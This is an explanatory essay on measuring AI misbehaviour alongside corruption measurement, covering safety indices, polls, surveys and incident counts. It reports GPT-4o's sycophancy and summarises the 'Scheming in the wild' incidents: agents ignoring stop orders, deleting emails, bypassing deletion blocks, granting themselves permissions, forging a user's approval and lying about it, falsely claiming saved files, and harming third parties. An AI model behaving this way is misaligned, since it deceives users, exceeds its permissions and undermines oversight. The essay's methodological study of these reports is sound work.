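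OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to the testers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

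So the testers were right, and the ratings were wrong or at least measured something else. They recorded whether people enjoyed the new version over a short trial, and people did. The A/B test was an especially poor check here because the training had partly aimed at what the test measured. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them, whether or not it has improved. Corruption indices have a milder version of this problem. Aid donors reward countries for good scores, but a government can't adapt to its raters' tastes as directly as training can adapt a model.

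OpenAI does, however, list user feedback among the signals it was monitoring during the weekend when it recognised the problem. It doesn't explain why feedback helped after the launch but misled the company before. Perhaps far more people were using the model by then, or they were writing complaints, which carry more information than clicks. OpenAI also still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. Such ratings can show researchers which kinds of fault to look for, as the disliked coding sessions at Meta did.

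The strongest case for expert opinion is that people can notice a fault nobody has thought to test for. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that OpenAI's testers sensed a problem even though the company was checking something like hundreds of signals before release. It also says that relying on such judgements feels risky, because it can be very hard to tell what is off about a model. This episode doesn't show how much to trust testers in general. OpenAI hasn't published how often they felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, and a tester who objected to every release would also have been right about this one. The testers' unease was a good reason to delay and investigate, but it could not measure how often the model flattered users.

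Training on human preferences doesn't always increase this kind of behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it didn't favour disempowering answers as users did, though it didn't select against them either.

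### What a company's safety grade contains

Expert panels also grade whole companies, and their grades can look like measurements of how well the companies' products behave. The best-known example is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. Most are professors of machine learning or AI governance, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. One runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

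Institute staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from what companies had published, and the rest from benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

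Most of the indicators concern policies, procedures and disclosure, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers, publishes its models' instructions, or has signed the EU's code of practice. One records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Only the Current Harms domain deals directly with what products do, but four of its nine indicators are scores on benchmark tests. The record of major safety incidents is the indicator that most clearly concerns behaviour after release, and it also takes account of how well the company responded.

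With equal weights within the domain, the incident record would contribute just under 2% of a company's overall grade (1/9 × 1/6). With the four benchmarks, the total would be about 9%. Reviewers can choose other weights, but Current Harms is one of six domains, so it can't contribute more than 17%.

The overall ranking and the ranking for Current Harms do in fact differ:

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current Harms |
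|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

Meta scores higher overall than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lower than both on Current Harms. Unlike Meta, neither has published a safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will identify and handle dangerous capabilities. A reader who chose a chatbot by overall grade would therefore be choosing partly by whether the company had published such documents.

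Even the Current Harms grade covers more than misbehaviour by AI systems. Reviewers marked xAI down because people reportedly used its Grok chatbot to make nude images of others, including minors. This is largely deliberate misuse, although better safeguards might have stopped it. Reviewers also considered military contracts. One reviewer described the domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm," and the Future of Life Institute agrees that it probably understates the harm.

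The grades also depend on how much a company discloses. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and that it has to take official reports as truthful. A company with good practices that disclosed little would get a bad grade, and one that disclosed a lot might get a better grade than it deserves. Reputation could also affect the grades. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, while Mistral gets an F in five. This could be because companies that are careful in one domain are careful in all of them, or because reviewers' general impressions of a company influence each grade, as Togo's reputation seems to have influenced experts' guesses about bribery there. Readers can't tell which from the published averages, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

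This also makes small changes hard to interpret. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. Its score then fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade to a C. Between the two editions, a new reviewer joined the panel and the institute added two indicators. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is much larger and harder to dismiss, though this was also the first time xAI did not return the questionnaire.

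None of this makes the index a bad guide to its subject, which is how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. Policies matter most for dangers that haven't happened yet, which are hard to assess from a count of today's errors. The reviewers also noticed that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, which no sample of conversations would show. But the index can't replace a production rate. Testing whether its grades predict that rate would require comparable rates from all nine companies, and even then the sample would be so small that the answer would be rough, as it was for the eight African cities.

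### What the public knows when it answers a poll

Polls find that Americans distrust AI and the people who make it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

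*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. The size of the gap depends on the question. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer that Pew offered. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

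Many survey respondents have little experience of AI. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Yet 93% were willing to say how much they trusted it, and 58% trusted it little or not at all. YouGov surveys people who signed up for its panel, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but far more people gave an opinion than used AI regularly. In Donchev and Ujhelyi's model, people with little experience of their own sensibly rely on reputation, and these respondents must learn most of what they know about AI's reputation from the news or from other people.

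News coverage doesn't seem to change every answer quickly, though. Quinnipiac's September poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, yet the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 53%, compared with 55% in March. People may judge AI's dangers separately from its everyday effects, or they may have made up their minds before the warnings.

When Pew first asked its question in 2021, with slightly different wording, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. It is hard to attribute this change to chatbots failing more often, since few people used one in 2021 and the newer models that Potts and Sudhof tested failed on far fewer of the same prompts than older ones had. People could still be encountering more failures in total because many more of them now use AI. They may also be worried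 about jobs, or about what AI will be able to do in ten years.

Much of the worry about AI is about people misusing it rather than the systems themselves misbehaving. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

Party loyalty explains little of the distrust, since 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited. A general distrust of institutions could explain more. In another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Someone who trusts neither may trust very few large organisations. Pollsters could use Olken's adjustment for general suspicion and ask the same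 people whether they trust the leaders of banks and carmakers, to see how much of the distrust is specific to AI.

Polls are the right way to measure trust itself, because trust is an opinion. Trust also has consequences, whether or not people are right about how often AI misbehaves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is useful information for a government considering such a law. Companies can't infer trust from their user numbers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use was still growing while views of AI tilted negative, even among younger adults. About half of Americans now use chatbots, so many people who distrust AI companies are probably also their customers.

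## Victim surveys, complaint sites and user reports

To learn how often AI systems misbehave, pollsters would have to ask people what has happened to them instead of whom they trust. Interviewers have asked about bribery this way for decades.

A survey, unlike a complaint site, includes people who have nothing to report. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 adults paid a bribe last year. In a random sample of 500 adults, about 50 will say they paid one, which gives a rate of 10%. A complaint site in the same town might also collect 50 accounts, but those could come from 1,000 victims of whom one in 20 wrote in, or from 100 victims of whom half did, and no one could tell which by reading the accounts more carefully.

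### How bribery surveys work

Transparency International runs a public survey, the Global Corruption Barometer, alongside its better-known index. The International Crime Victims Survey, which Donchev and Ujhelyi used, included a question about bribes alongside questions about burglary and theft. The World Bank interviews firms' owners and managers for its Enterprise Surveys.

Interviewers ask about a fixed recall period, usually the past year. Without one, a person of 60 would report more bribes than a person of 20 just from having lived longer. People still forget small payments and misdate memorable ones, so a bribe from 18 months ago gets counted in the past year. A shorter period reduces the forgetting but leaves fewer events to count.

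Most bribery surveys also have a filter question. Interviewers for the Barometer first ask whether a person has dealt with the police, a hospital or another public service, and only then whether they paid a bribe there. The filter matters because contact with officials changes over time, which can change the share of people who pay bribes even when officials are just as corrupt. If 30% of the Nigerians who dealt with officials had paid a bribe in both 2019 and 2023, the share of all Nigerians who paid one would still have fallen from about 19% to 17%, because fewer people dealt with officials in 2023.

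The World Bank asks firms about particular dealings, such as a tax inspection or an application for an electricity connection. From the answers it can calculate both the share of firms that faced at least one bribe request and the share of dealings in which an official made one. The share of firms rises with the number of dealings each firm has, because every dealing is another chance to meet a corrupt official. The share of dealings doesn't rise in this way, so it is the closest measure in corruption research to an AI system's rate of misbehaviour in production.

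None of this helps if people lie. Someone who paid a bribe has usually broken the law and may not want to tell a stranger. In 1965 the American statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way round this, known as randomised response, in which chance hides each person's answer. In one common version, the person rolls a die where the interviewer can't see it. On a 1 they must say "yes", on a 6 they must say "no", and on anything else they answer truthfully. A "yes" then admits nothing, but the researcher can still work out the total:

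share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people say yes, about 167 of them because of the die. The other 133 come from the roughly 667 people who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20%. If only 12% had admitted to a bribe when asked directly, the 8-point gap would be an estimate of the share of people who were hiding one.

The die protects privacy but adds noise, so the margin of error here is about 4.3 percentage points, against 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Reducing it to 2.5 would take nearly three times as many interviews. People also have to trust the die. If one person in ten says "no" whatever they roll, the 300 "yes" answers fall to 270 and the estimate falls to 15.5%, so this method can understate bribery too.

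A list experiment hides individual answers without using a die. Interviewers read four harmless activities to half the sample and ask only how many apply. The other half hears the same four plus "paid a bribe". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of people are estimated to have paid a bribe. This estimate is also noisy, because most of the variation in the counts comes from the harmless items.

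These methods would probably help less in a survey about AI. Some users do have something to hide, such as an employee who broke company rules by pasting a chatbot's invented figures into a report. But most people whose chatbot misled them have done nothing illegal. If they don't report it, the more likely reason is that they never found out, and privacy doesn't help people report something they don't know about.

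### What 49,000 complaints could show about bribery in India

I Paid a Bribe is an Indian complaint site that Janaagraha, a non-profit organisation in Bangalore, started in 2010. Visitors file reports in three categories, for people who paid a bribe, refused to or didn't have to. As IJNet's *"I Paid a Bribe" uses crowdsourcing to track corruption in India* explains, the site shows the raw reports and sortable figures on the number and size of payments. By the autumn of 2015 it had nearly 49,000 reports from 645 towns and cities, according to BOOM's *I paid a bribe*.

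The site promised visitors that their reports would "provide a snapshot of bribes occurring across your city", a line The Asia Foundation quotes in an interview about the project. This was an overstatement. If only 1% of India's roughly 800 million adults paid a single bribe each year, which is surely too low, there would be 8 million bribes a year. The site was collecting about 10,000 reports a year, or one for every 800 bribes. Nobody knows how people who reported bribes differed from those who didn't.

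This affects even simple rankings. In the same interview, the interviewee named the police when asked which institutions take the most bribes. That may be correct, or people may be more willing to complain about a policeman than about the clerk who registers their house. LocalCircles' *India Corruption Survey 2019* (2019) listed property registration ahead of the police among the departments where officials demanded bribes. It also reported that 51% of respondents had paid a bribe in the past 12 months. LocalCircles polls people through its own online platform, so the 51% isn't a reliable rate for India either, but the survey does specify a recall period and count the people who said no.

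Borooah's *Corruption in India* deals with part of the problem by studying only one kind of bribe, so that the payments are at least comparable. Before India issues a passport, a police officer verifies the applicant's identity, and some officers ask for money to do it. Economists call this a harassment bribe because the applicant is entitled to the passport anyway. But nearly half of the people who reported such a bribe lived in eight big cities, which hold fewer than one in ten Indians. Perhaps more people there apply for passports, or more of them have internet access and have heard of the site. Officers there may also be greedier. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need the number of passport applications in each city and the share of bribes that get reported, and the complaints don't include either figure.

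The reports are more useful for describing how bribery works. *I Paid A Bribe* (2025), a study that shares the site's name, uses them to describe types of corruption, the amounts paid, and differences between regions and sectors. It argues that surveys describe corruption in general terms, whereas reducing it requires targeted measures. This is a good argument, because an official redesigning passport checks needs to know at which step the policeman asks for money, and a few detailed accounts can show that even if they come from unusual people. The amounts deserve more caution, since someone who paid an outrageous sum is probably more likely to write in than someone who paid the usual rate.

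*I Paid A Bribe* also argues that reports collected in real time suffer less from faulty memory than surveys do. That holds for people who report promptly, but the site doesn't require them to. Its invitation, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *I Paid a Bribe*, asks for "any recent or old bribes you have paid", so a rise in reports one month could include bribes from years earlier.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

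For AI, the closest equivalent to I Paid a Bribe is the social network X, where users post screenshots of chatbots and agents misbehaving. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched these posts systematically in *Scheming in the wild*. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

They study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that the system's developers or users do not intend). They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be either covert or misaligned without being both. They therefore include an agent that openly ignores an order to stop, as well as one that pretends to have run a test.

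The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include a word suggesting misconduct ("sabotage", "without permission") or alarm ("yikes", "terrifying"), and contain an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

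| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer in charge, turned it down, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him for "gatekeeping". In a lower-scoring case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message in the user's name approving a website's launch, launched the site, and then insisted that the user had sent the message.

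Most of the incidents are less clear. Of the 698, 516 (74%) got a 5, the lowest score that counts. A 5 means that a scheming-related explanation is more likely than an innocent one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. With a cutoff of 6, the total would have been 182, so it depends heavily on how one language model scores borderline posts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the model's scores on 52 posts. Two human experts scored the same posts using the same guide, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70. A weighted kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The researchers then combined the experts' scores into a consensus and compared nine language models with it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus most closely, at 0.77.

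This is decent evidence that the model scores posts roughly as an expert would. It doesn't show that the model scores them better than a person, because the average of two people's scores has less individual error than either score alone and is therefore easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the 52 posts to include irrelevant ones and examples of every behaviour. Clear examples and clear rejects are easier to score than the borderline posts that make up most of the final count.

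The bigger problem is that 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate, and even a small rate could produce many false reports. If the model gave a 5 to one in every 500 posts that don't deserve it, there would be about 365 false reports among some 183,000 posts, or 41% of the 895. A check on 52 posts would most likely find no such error. Scoring a random 200 of the 895 by hand would give a far better estimate of how many are sound.

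The check also couldn't show whether a screenshot was genuine, because the experts and the models all saw the same picture. Many of the posts include confessions, which are weak evidence because a sycophantic model will often agree with an accusation whether or not it's true. One agent, for example, recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a system, and admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it.

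The researchers also counted some events more than once. They counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, but they describe one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up about a wiped codebase also on the list, and a third as a round-up of several companies' mishaps. The database deletion appears to be one that Fortune had covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A handful of duplicates hardly changes a total of 698, and the researchers merged posts well elsewhere, combining 112 about the deleted emails into a single incident. But the Replit case shows that the study dates posts rather than events, as a complaint site does when it accepts reports of old bribes.

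### Testing the 4.9-fold rise

The study's headline is that incidents rose 4.9-fold in five months. To see whether people were simply talking more about AI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two other counts from X:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

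Incidents grew much faster than the other two counts, so an increase in complaints about AI or in discussion of deception can't alone explain the rise. Chance isn't a plausible explanation either, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of months, since the daily counts over the whole period show growth of about 47% a month. When the researchers allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, growth was slower but still clear. Their published coefficient works out at roughly 27% a month.

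But neither comparison measures how much people use AI agents, which is the exposure that matters most here. Several new agents came out during the study, including OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out errands on a person's computer. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, so its agents had almost no chance to misbehave in the study's first month, and by the last month one of them had caused the most widely shared incident in the data. People who start using agents don't necessarily post more about AI deception in general, so a rapid rise in agent use could raise the number of incidents much faster than the number of posts.

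Better evidence could have the same effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to give a 0 to any post without a transcript, however serious the accusation. Coding agents print their steps on the screen, where users can easily capture them, and users who have seen other people's screenshots learn what a convincing one looks like. If the number of agent sessions tripled and users became 63% more likely to post usable evidence when something went wrong, recorded incidents would rise 4.9-fold (3 × 1.63) even if agents misbehaved in the same share of sessions.

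Agents may well have become worse, or have started doing longer tasks with more chances to go wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rightly accept that their method can't reliably track changes in the tendency to scheme, because they don't know how many interactions passed without incident. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they suggest that the counts can indicate whether such behaviour is becoming more or less prevalent. If companies published the monthly number of agent sessions, outsiders could at least adjust for growing use, though they'd still have to guess at changes in reporting.

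The think tank has kept the count going as the Loss of Control Observatory, and its later figures show how much the apparent trend depends on the starting month. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the 158 in June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026). The average reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, but that was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. June was unusually low, at about 5 a day. Fluctuations in reporting seem a more likely explanation than AI systems improving greatly between March and June and then getting worse in July.

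The total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by early August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the year's cases, and that the observatory thinks it undercounts incidents because it relies on people reporting them on X. It surely does undercount them, but this distorts the trend only if the share of incidents that people report changes.

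The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. The OECD, whose monitor draws on news stories, logged the observatory's 300-odd July cases as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

The posts can establish that a behaviour happens at all. Critics of laboratory tests for scheming have argued that researchers set up artificial situations that push a model into misconduct. A single well-documented case from ordinary use answers part of that criticism. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found agents getting round blocks on deleting files, giving themselves extra permissions and keeping up false stories for months. They compare their method with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. Such a scheme can alert a regulator to an unexpected reaction, but the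 regulator needs other data to find out how common it is.

### Asking a sample about AI

A representative survey could fill part of the gap. The closest attempt so far is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The sample was good. In October and November 2024, the researchers invited 5,650 members of a randomly selected panel, and 3,513 UK residents (62%) took part. Among other things, the researchers asked participants about four online harms that "may have been AI-generated".

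| Harm | Share who had encountered it |
|---|---|
| False information | 61% |
| Financial fraud or scams | 58% |
| Deepfake images or videos | 58% |
| Content promoting violence, abuse or hate | 39% |

67% had encountered at least one of these a few times, and 39% many times. The report's summary describes this as high exposure to "AI-generated harms", which leaves out the important qualifier "may have been". For each harm, at least 20% of people weren't sure whether AI had been involved. The others can't always have known either, because a scam email written by a chatbot can look just like one written by a person, and a good deepfake looks like an ordinary video.

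These questions are about halfway between events and impressions. Receiving a fraudulent message is an event, and the person usually knows about it, but whether AI produced it is a guess. The published results also give only rough frequencies and no recall period, so comparing them with a future survey wouldn't show whether the yearly rate had changed. Age makes the answers harder to interpret too. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% said they had come across deepfakes, but young people may see more of them, be better at spotting them, or be quicker to suspect one.

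More importantly, most of these harms are deliberate misuse, in which the AI system does what its user wants. Even with perfect answers to the question, the researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about how often chatbots fail their own users. The survey found that 40% of people had used a general-purpose chatbot or similar tool, so the researchers could have asked this group about such failures.

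Newer British surveys mostly measure attitudes. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people worry about AI's effect on the economy. The college's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* comes slightly closer to measuring experience because it covers people's reasons for limiting their use. The most common reason, at 29%, was concern about privacy, security and compliance, but people can have that concern without a chatbot ever having leaked their data.

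The UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT, provides a better model. It asked people who use government websites which problems they had encountered. 49% had encountered none, 16% said the process took too long, and 13% couldn't remember a username or password. DSIT put the question only to users and listed specific problems that a person can recognise. Interviewers for a survey on AI could likewise ask people whether they had used a coding agent in the past month, roughly how many times, and whether it had deleted or overwritten anything they wanted to keep.

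Such a survey would work only for fairly common problems. If it sampled 3,500 people, 40% of whom used AI, and each user had 100 sessions in the recall period, it would cover 140,000 sessions. If a kind of misbehaviour occurred in one session in 10,000, the sample would contain 14 cases. If users noticed a tenth of those, interviewers would hear of only one or two, and one person's faulty memory could double the estimate. For a problem that occurred in one session in 100 and that most users noticed, the same survey would find hundreds of cases and give a useful rate.

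### What users are able to report

Users are good witnesses when an AI system does something they can see and didn't want, such as carrying on after they told it to stop. Most will still remember it a month later. A well-designed user survey could measure such events almost as well as bribery surveys measure bribery, and posts on X can show what form the problem takes.

Users are much worse at noticing deception than other misbehaviour. In one case from X, Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved some files to disk, and the user discovered that it hadn't only when the data disappeared. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written reasoning differs from what actually led to its answer, and they suggest that it may be too subtle for users to notice. A lack of complaints about such behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is rare.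 The number of reports could even fall if models became better at deceiving people.

Developers can rerun a test or look up which files an agent changed, which may be part of the reason they post most of the cases. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement has no such record to check. A count based on user reports will therefore make coding agents look worse than medical or legal chatbots, even if both kinds misbehave equally often.

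People whose false beliefs a chatbot confirms are often pleased with it, as Anthropic's data on thumbs-up ratings showed, so they are unlikely to post a screenshot as evidence of misbehaviour. If they did, the scoring model would probably discard it, because its instructions were to exclude or heavily penalise posts by people who seem paranoid or conspiratorial. That rule keeps a lot of nonsense out of the data, but it also removes the accounts of some of the people a sycophantic chatbot is most likely to harm.

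The victim is sometimes someone other than the user. One of the observatory's recent cases, described in Eastern Eye, involved an OpenClaw agent working for a member of an Australian gym. The agent got the member into a popular morning class by removing someone else from the waiting list, apparently without the member's knowledge. It later apologised to the member but couldn't put the other person back. That person probably assumed the class was full, and would honestly answer "no" if an interviewer asked whether an AI system had harmed them in the past year.

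## Counting court cases, news stories and AI incidents

Surveys and complaint sites mostly accept people's reports without checking them. A recorded case has gone through some kind of check, because a court convicted someone, a newspaper printed the story or an editor accepted it into a database. This makes each case more believable, but the total then depends on how many cases the courts, newspapers and editors process.

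### Convictions and headlines

The US Department of Justice publishes a yearly count of the people federal prosecutors have convicted of corruption in each district, and researchers divide it by population to compare states. If one state has twice as many convictions per head as its neighbour, the count alone can't show whether its officials take twice as many bribes or its prosecutors spend twice as much time on corruption. Prosecutors' effort does seem to affect the count, since Alt and Lassen found in a 2012 study of American states that more prosecutors meant more corruption convictions, other things being equal.

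Comparing states is still safer than comparing countries. Escresa and Picci (2017), in *A New Cross-National Measure of Corruption*, point out that comparing case counts assumes equally strict enforcement everywhere, which is plausible within one country but not across the world. Where corruption is widespread, the judges may be corrupt too. Suppose 10,000 officials in one country take bribes and its courts convict one in 1,000 of them, while in another country 500 do and the courts convict one in ten. The more corrupt country then records 10 convictions and the cleaner one 50.

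News stories appear long before verdicts do, so some researchers count those instead. In 2018, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an index built by searching several hundred million news articles for reports of corruption in each country. Dividing such a count by all the articles about a country stops famous countries from looking corrupt just because reporters write about them more. It doesn't correct for fear, and in a country that jails reporters, bribery may produce no stories at all. A government that starts arresting corrupt officials will also produce a burst of stories about corruption just as corruption may be falling. The IMF's economists built a second index for news about anti-corruption efforts, but a story about an arrest usually belongs in both.

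### Bribery cases that other countries prosecute

Escresa and Picci found a way to count corruption cases without relying on a country's own courts. The United States has banned its companies from bribing foreign officials since 1977, and 41 countries have signed a convention, in force since 1999, that requires similar laws. If an American firm bribes a Chinese official, American prosecutors can pursue the firm even if no Chinese court would hear the case.

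Escresa and Picci collected 979 cross-border cases from 1998 to 2012 and dropped the 183 that the official's own country had pursued first. They compared the other 796 with what trade would predict. In 315 of them, American authorities had pursued American firms. China bought 9.29% of American exports, so if officials everywhere were equally corrupt, about 29 of the 315 cases would have involved Chinese officials. In fact 65 did. The same calculation works for any pair of countries:

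| Firms from | Officials from | Share of exports | Cases expected from trade | Cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (315 cases) | China | 9.29% | 29.3 | 65 |
| United States | Austria | 0.31% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Germany (56 cases) | China | 3.96% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Germany | Austria | 5.62% | 3.1 | 3 |

To score a country, Escresa and Picci add up its cases from all the prosecuting countries:

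index = 100 × recorded cases ÷ cases expected from trade

A score of 100 is average and higher scores mean more corruption. On the four rows above, China would get 219 and Austria 97.

If German prosecutors doubled their efforts and caught twice as many bribes in every country, Germany would have 112 cases. Of these, 8 would involve China, and the number predicted from trade would be 4.4. The ratio of actual to predicted cases would stay the same because both numbers would double. Busy prosecutors therefore don't make any one country look worse, though their cases get more weight in the combined score.

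The trade figures similarly adjust for exposure. China has the most cases of any country, 88, and Malawi has only three. But Malawi trades so little that about 0.03 cases would be expected there, so it ranks as the most corrupt of about 125 countries, while China ranks as the 36th least corrupt.

Some bias remains, because the method works only if prosecutors are as likely to catch a bribe in one foreign country as in another. Escresa and Picci cite two studies of American enforcement that found little evidence against this, apart from slightly more cases in countries that had agreed to cooperate with American regulators. They propose testing their assumptions by comparing results from different countries' prosecutors, but their own figures for China fail that test. China's published score, based on all 88 cases, is 145, which implies that about 61 cases were expected from trade. Excluding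 the American and German cases in the table leaves 19 cases, when about 29 were expected. China therefore looks more than twice as corrupt as average in the American cases and cleaner than average in most of the others. American prosecutors may look harder at China, or American firms may do more business with its government.

Exports are also a rough measure of how often firms deal with officials. Mexico had 14 cases, compared with the 48 predicted from trade, so it ranks as the 21st cleanest country, just ahead of South Korea and Austria. That is 31 places better than on Transparency International's index and 35 better than on the World Bank's. A simpler explanation than unusually honest officials, though that may be true, is that a lot of American exports to Mexico are parts for factories, so no official has to buy them. Countries where the state runs the hospitals can look more corrupt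 than they are, because bribing a doctor there counts as bribing an official. Escresa and Picci recalculated the index without health and telecoms, and the ranking barely changed.

Small countries' scores can depend on a single case. The Bahamas had one, which gave it a score of 99 and a rank 97 places better than the one the World Bank gave it. A second case would have doubled the score. Because cases are so scarce, the index combines 15 years of them, so it can't be used to tell whether corruption rose or fell in that time.

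Even so, the ranking mostly matches opinion. Its correlation with Transparency International's index is −0.78, which is negative because that index gives clean countries high scores. The largest disagreements follow little pattern. Greece ranks as 27 places more corrupt than on that index and Mali as 54 places more, while countries in the Americas tend to rank as cleaner. Region, wealth, press freedom and the other characteristics that Escresa and Picci tried explained only about a third of the differences.

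The agreement lends some support to perception scores, since prosecutors' files and experts' opinions are different sources. But they aren't fully independent. If prosecutors look harder at countries with a reputation for corruption, the case index will partly reflect that reputation too. The case index matched ordinary people's experience about as well as Transparency International's index did. In 56 countries with a household survey on bribes, the case index had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey, and Transparency International's index had one of −0.80.

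### What the AI Incident Database records

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. It tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm is a harm that something outside the system prevented. For example, a robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot's own safeguard stops it.

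These rules leave out most misbehaviour by chatbots and agents. A false answer counts as an incident only if it leads to real harm, for instance because someone relied on it. An invented legal quotation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but not if the lawyer catches it in a draft. More careful lawyers would therefore reduce the number of incidents even if the model invented just as many quotations. Nearly all the faults that Nanda and colleagues found in Meta's coding sessions would be too minor for the database, and rightly so, since its purpose is to record harm.

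The editors also group all documents about the same event under one incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, they file the regulator's notice with the newspaper stories about the blockage. Otherwise, the number of incidents would largely measure publicity.

Merging is harder when it is unclear where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family. For influence campaigns, the current guide allows one record for the whole campaign and another for a single notable video. The yearly total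 therefore includes events of very different sizes, from a national scandal to one embarrassing court filing.

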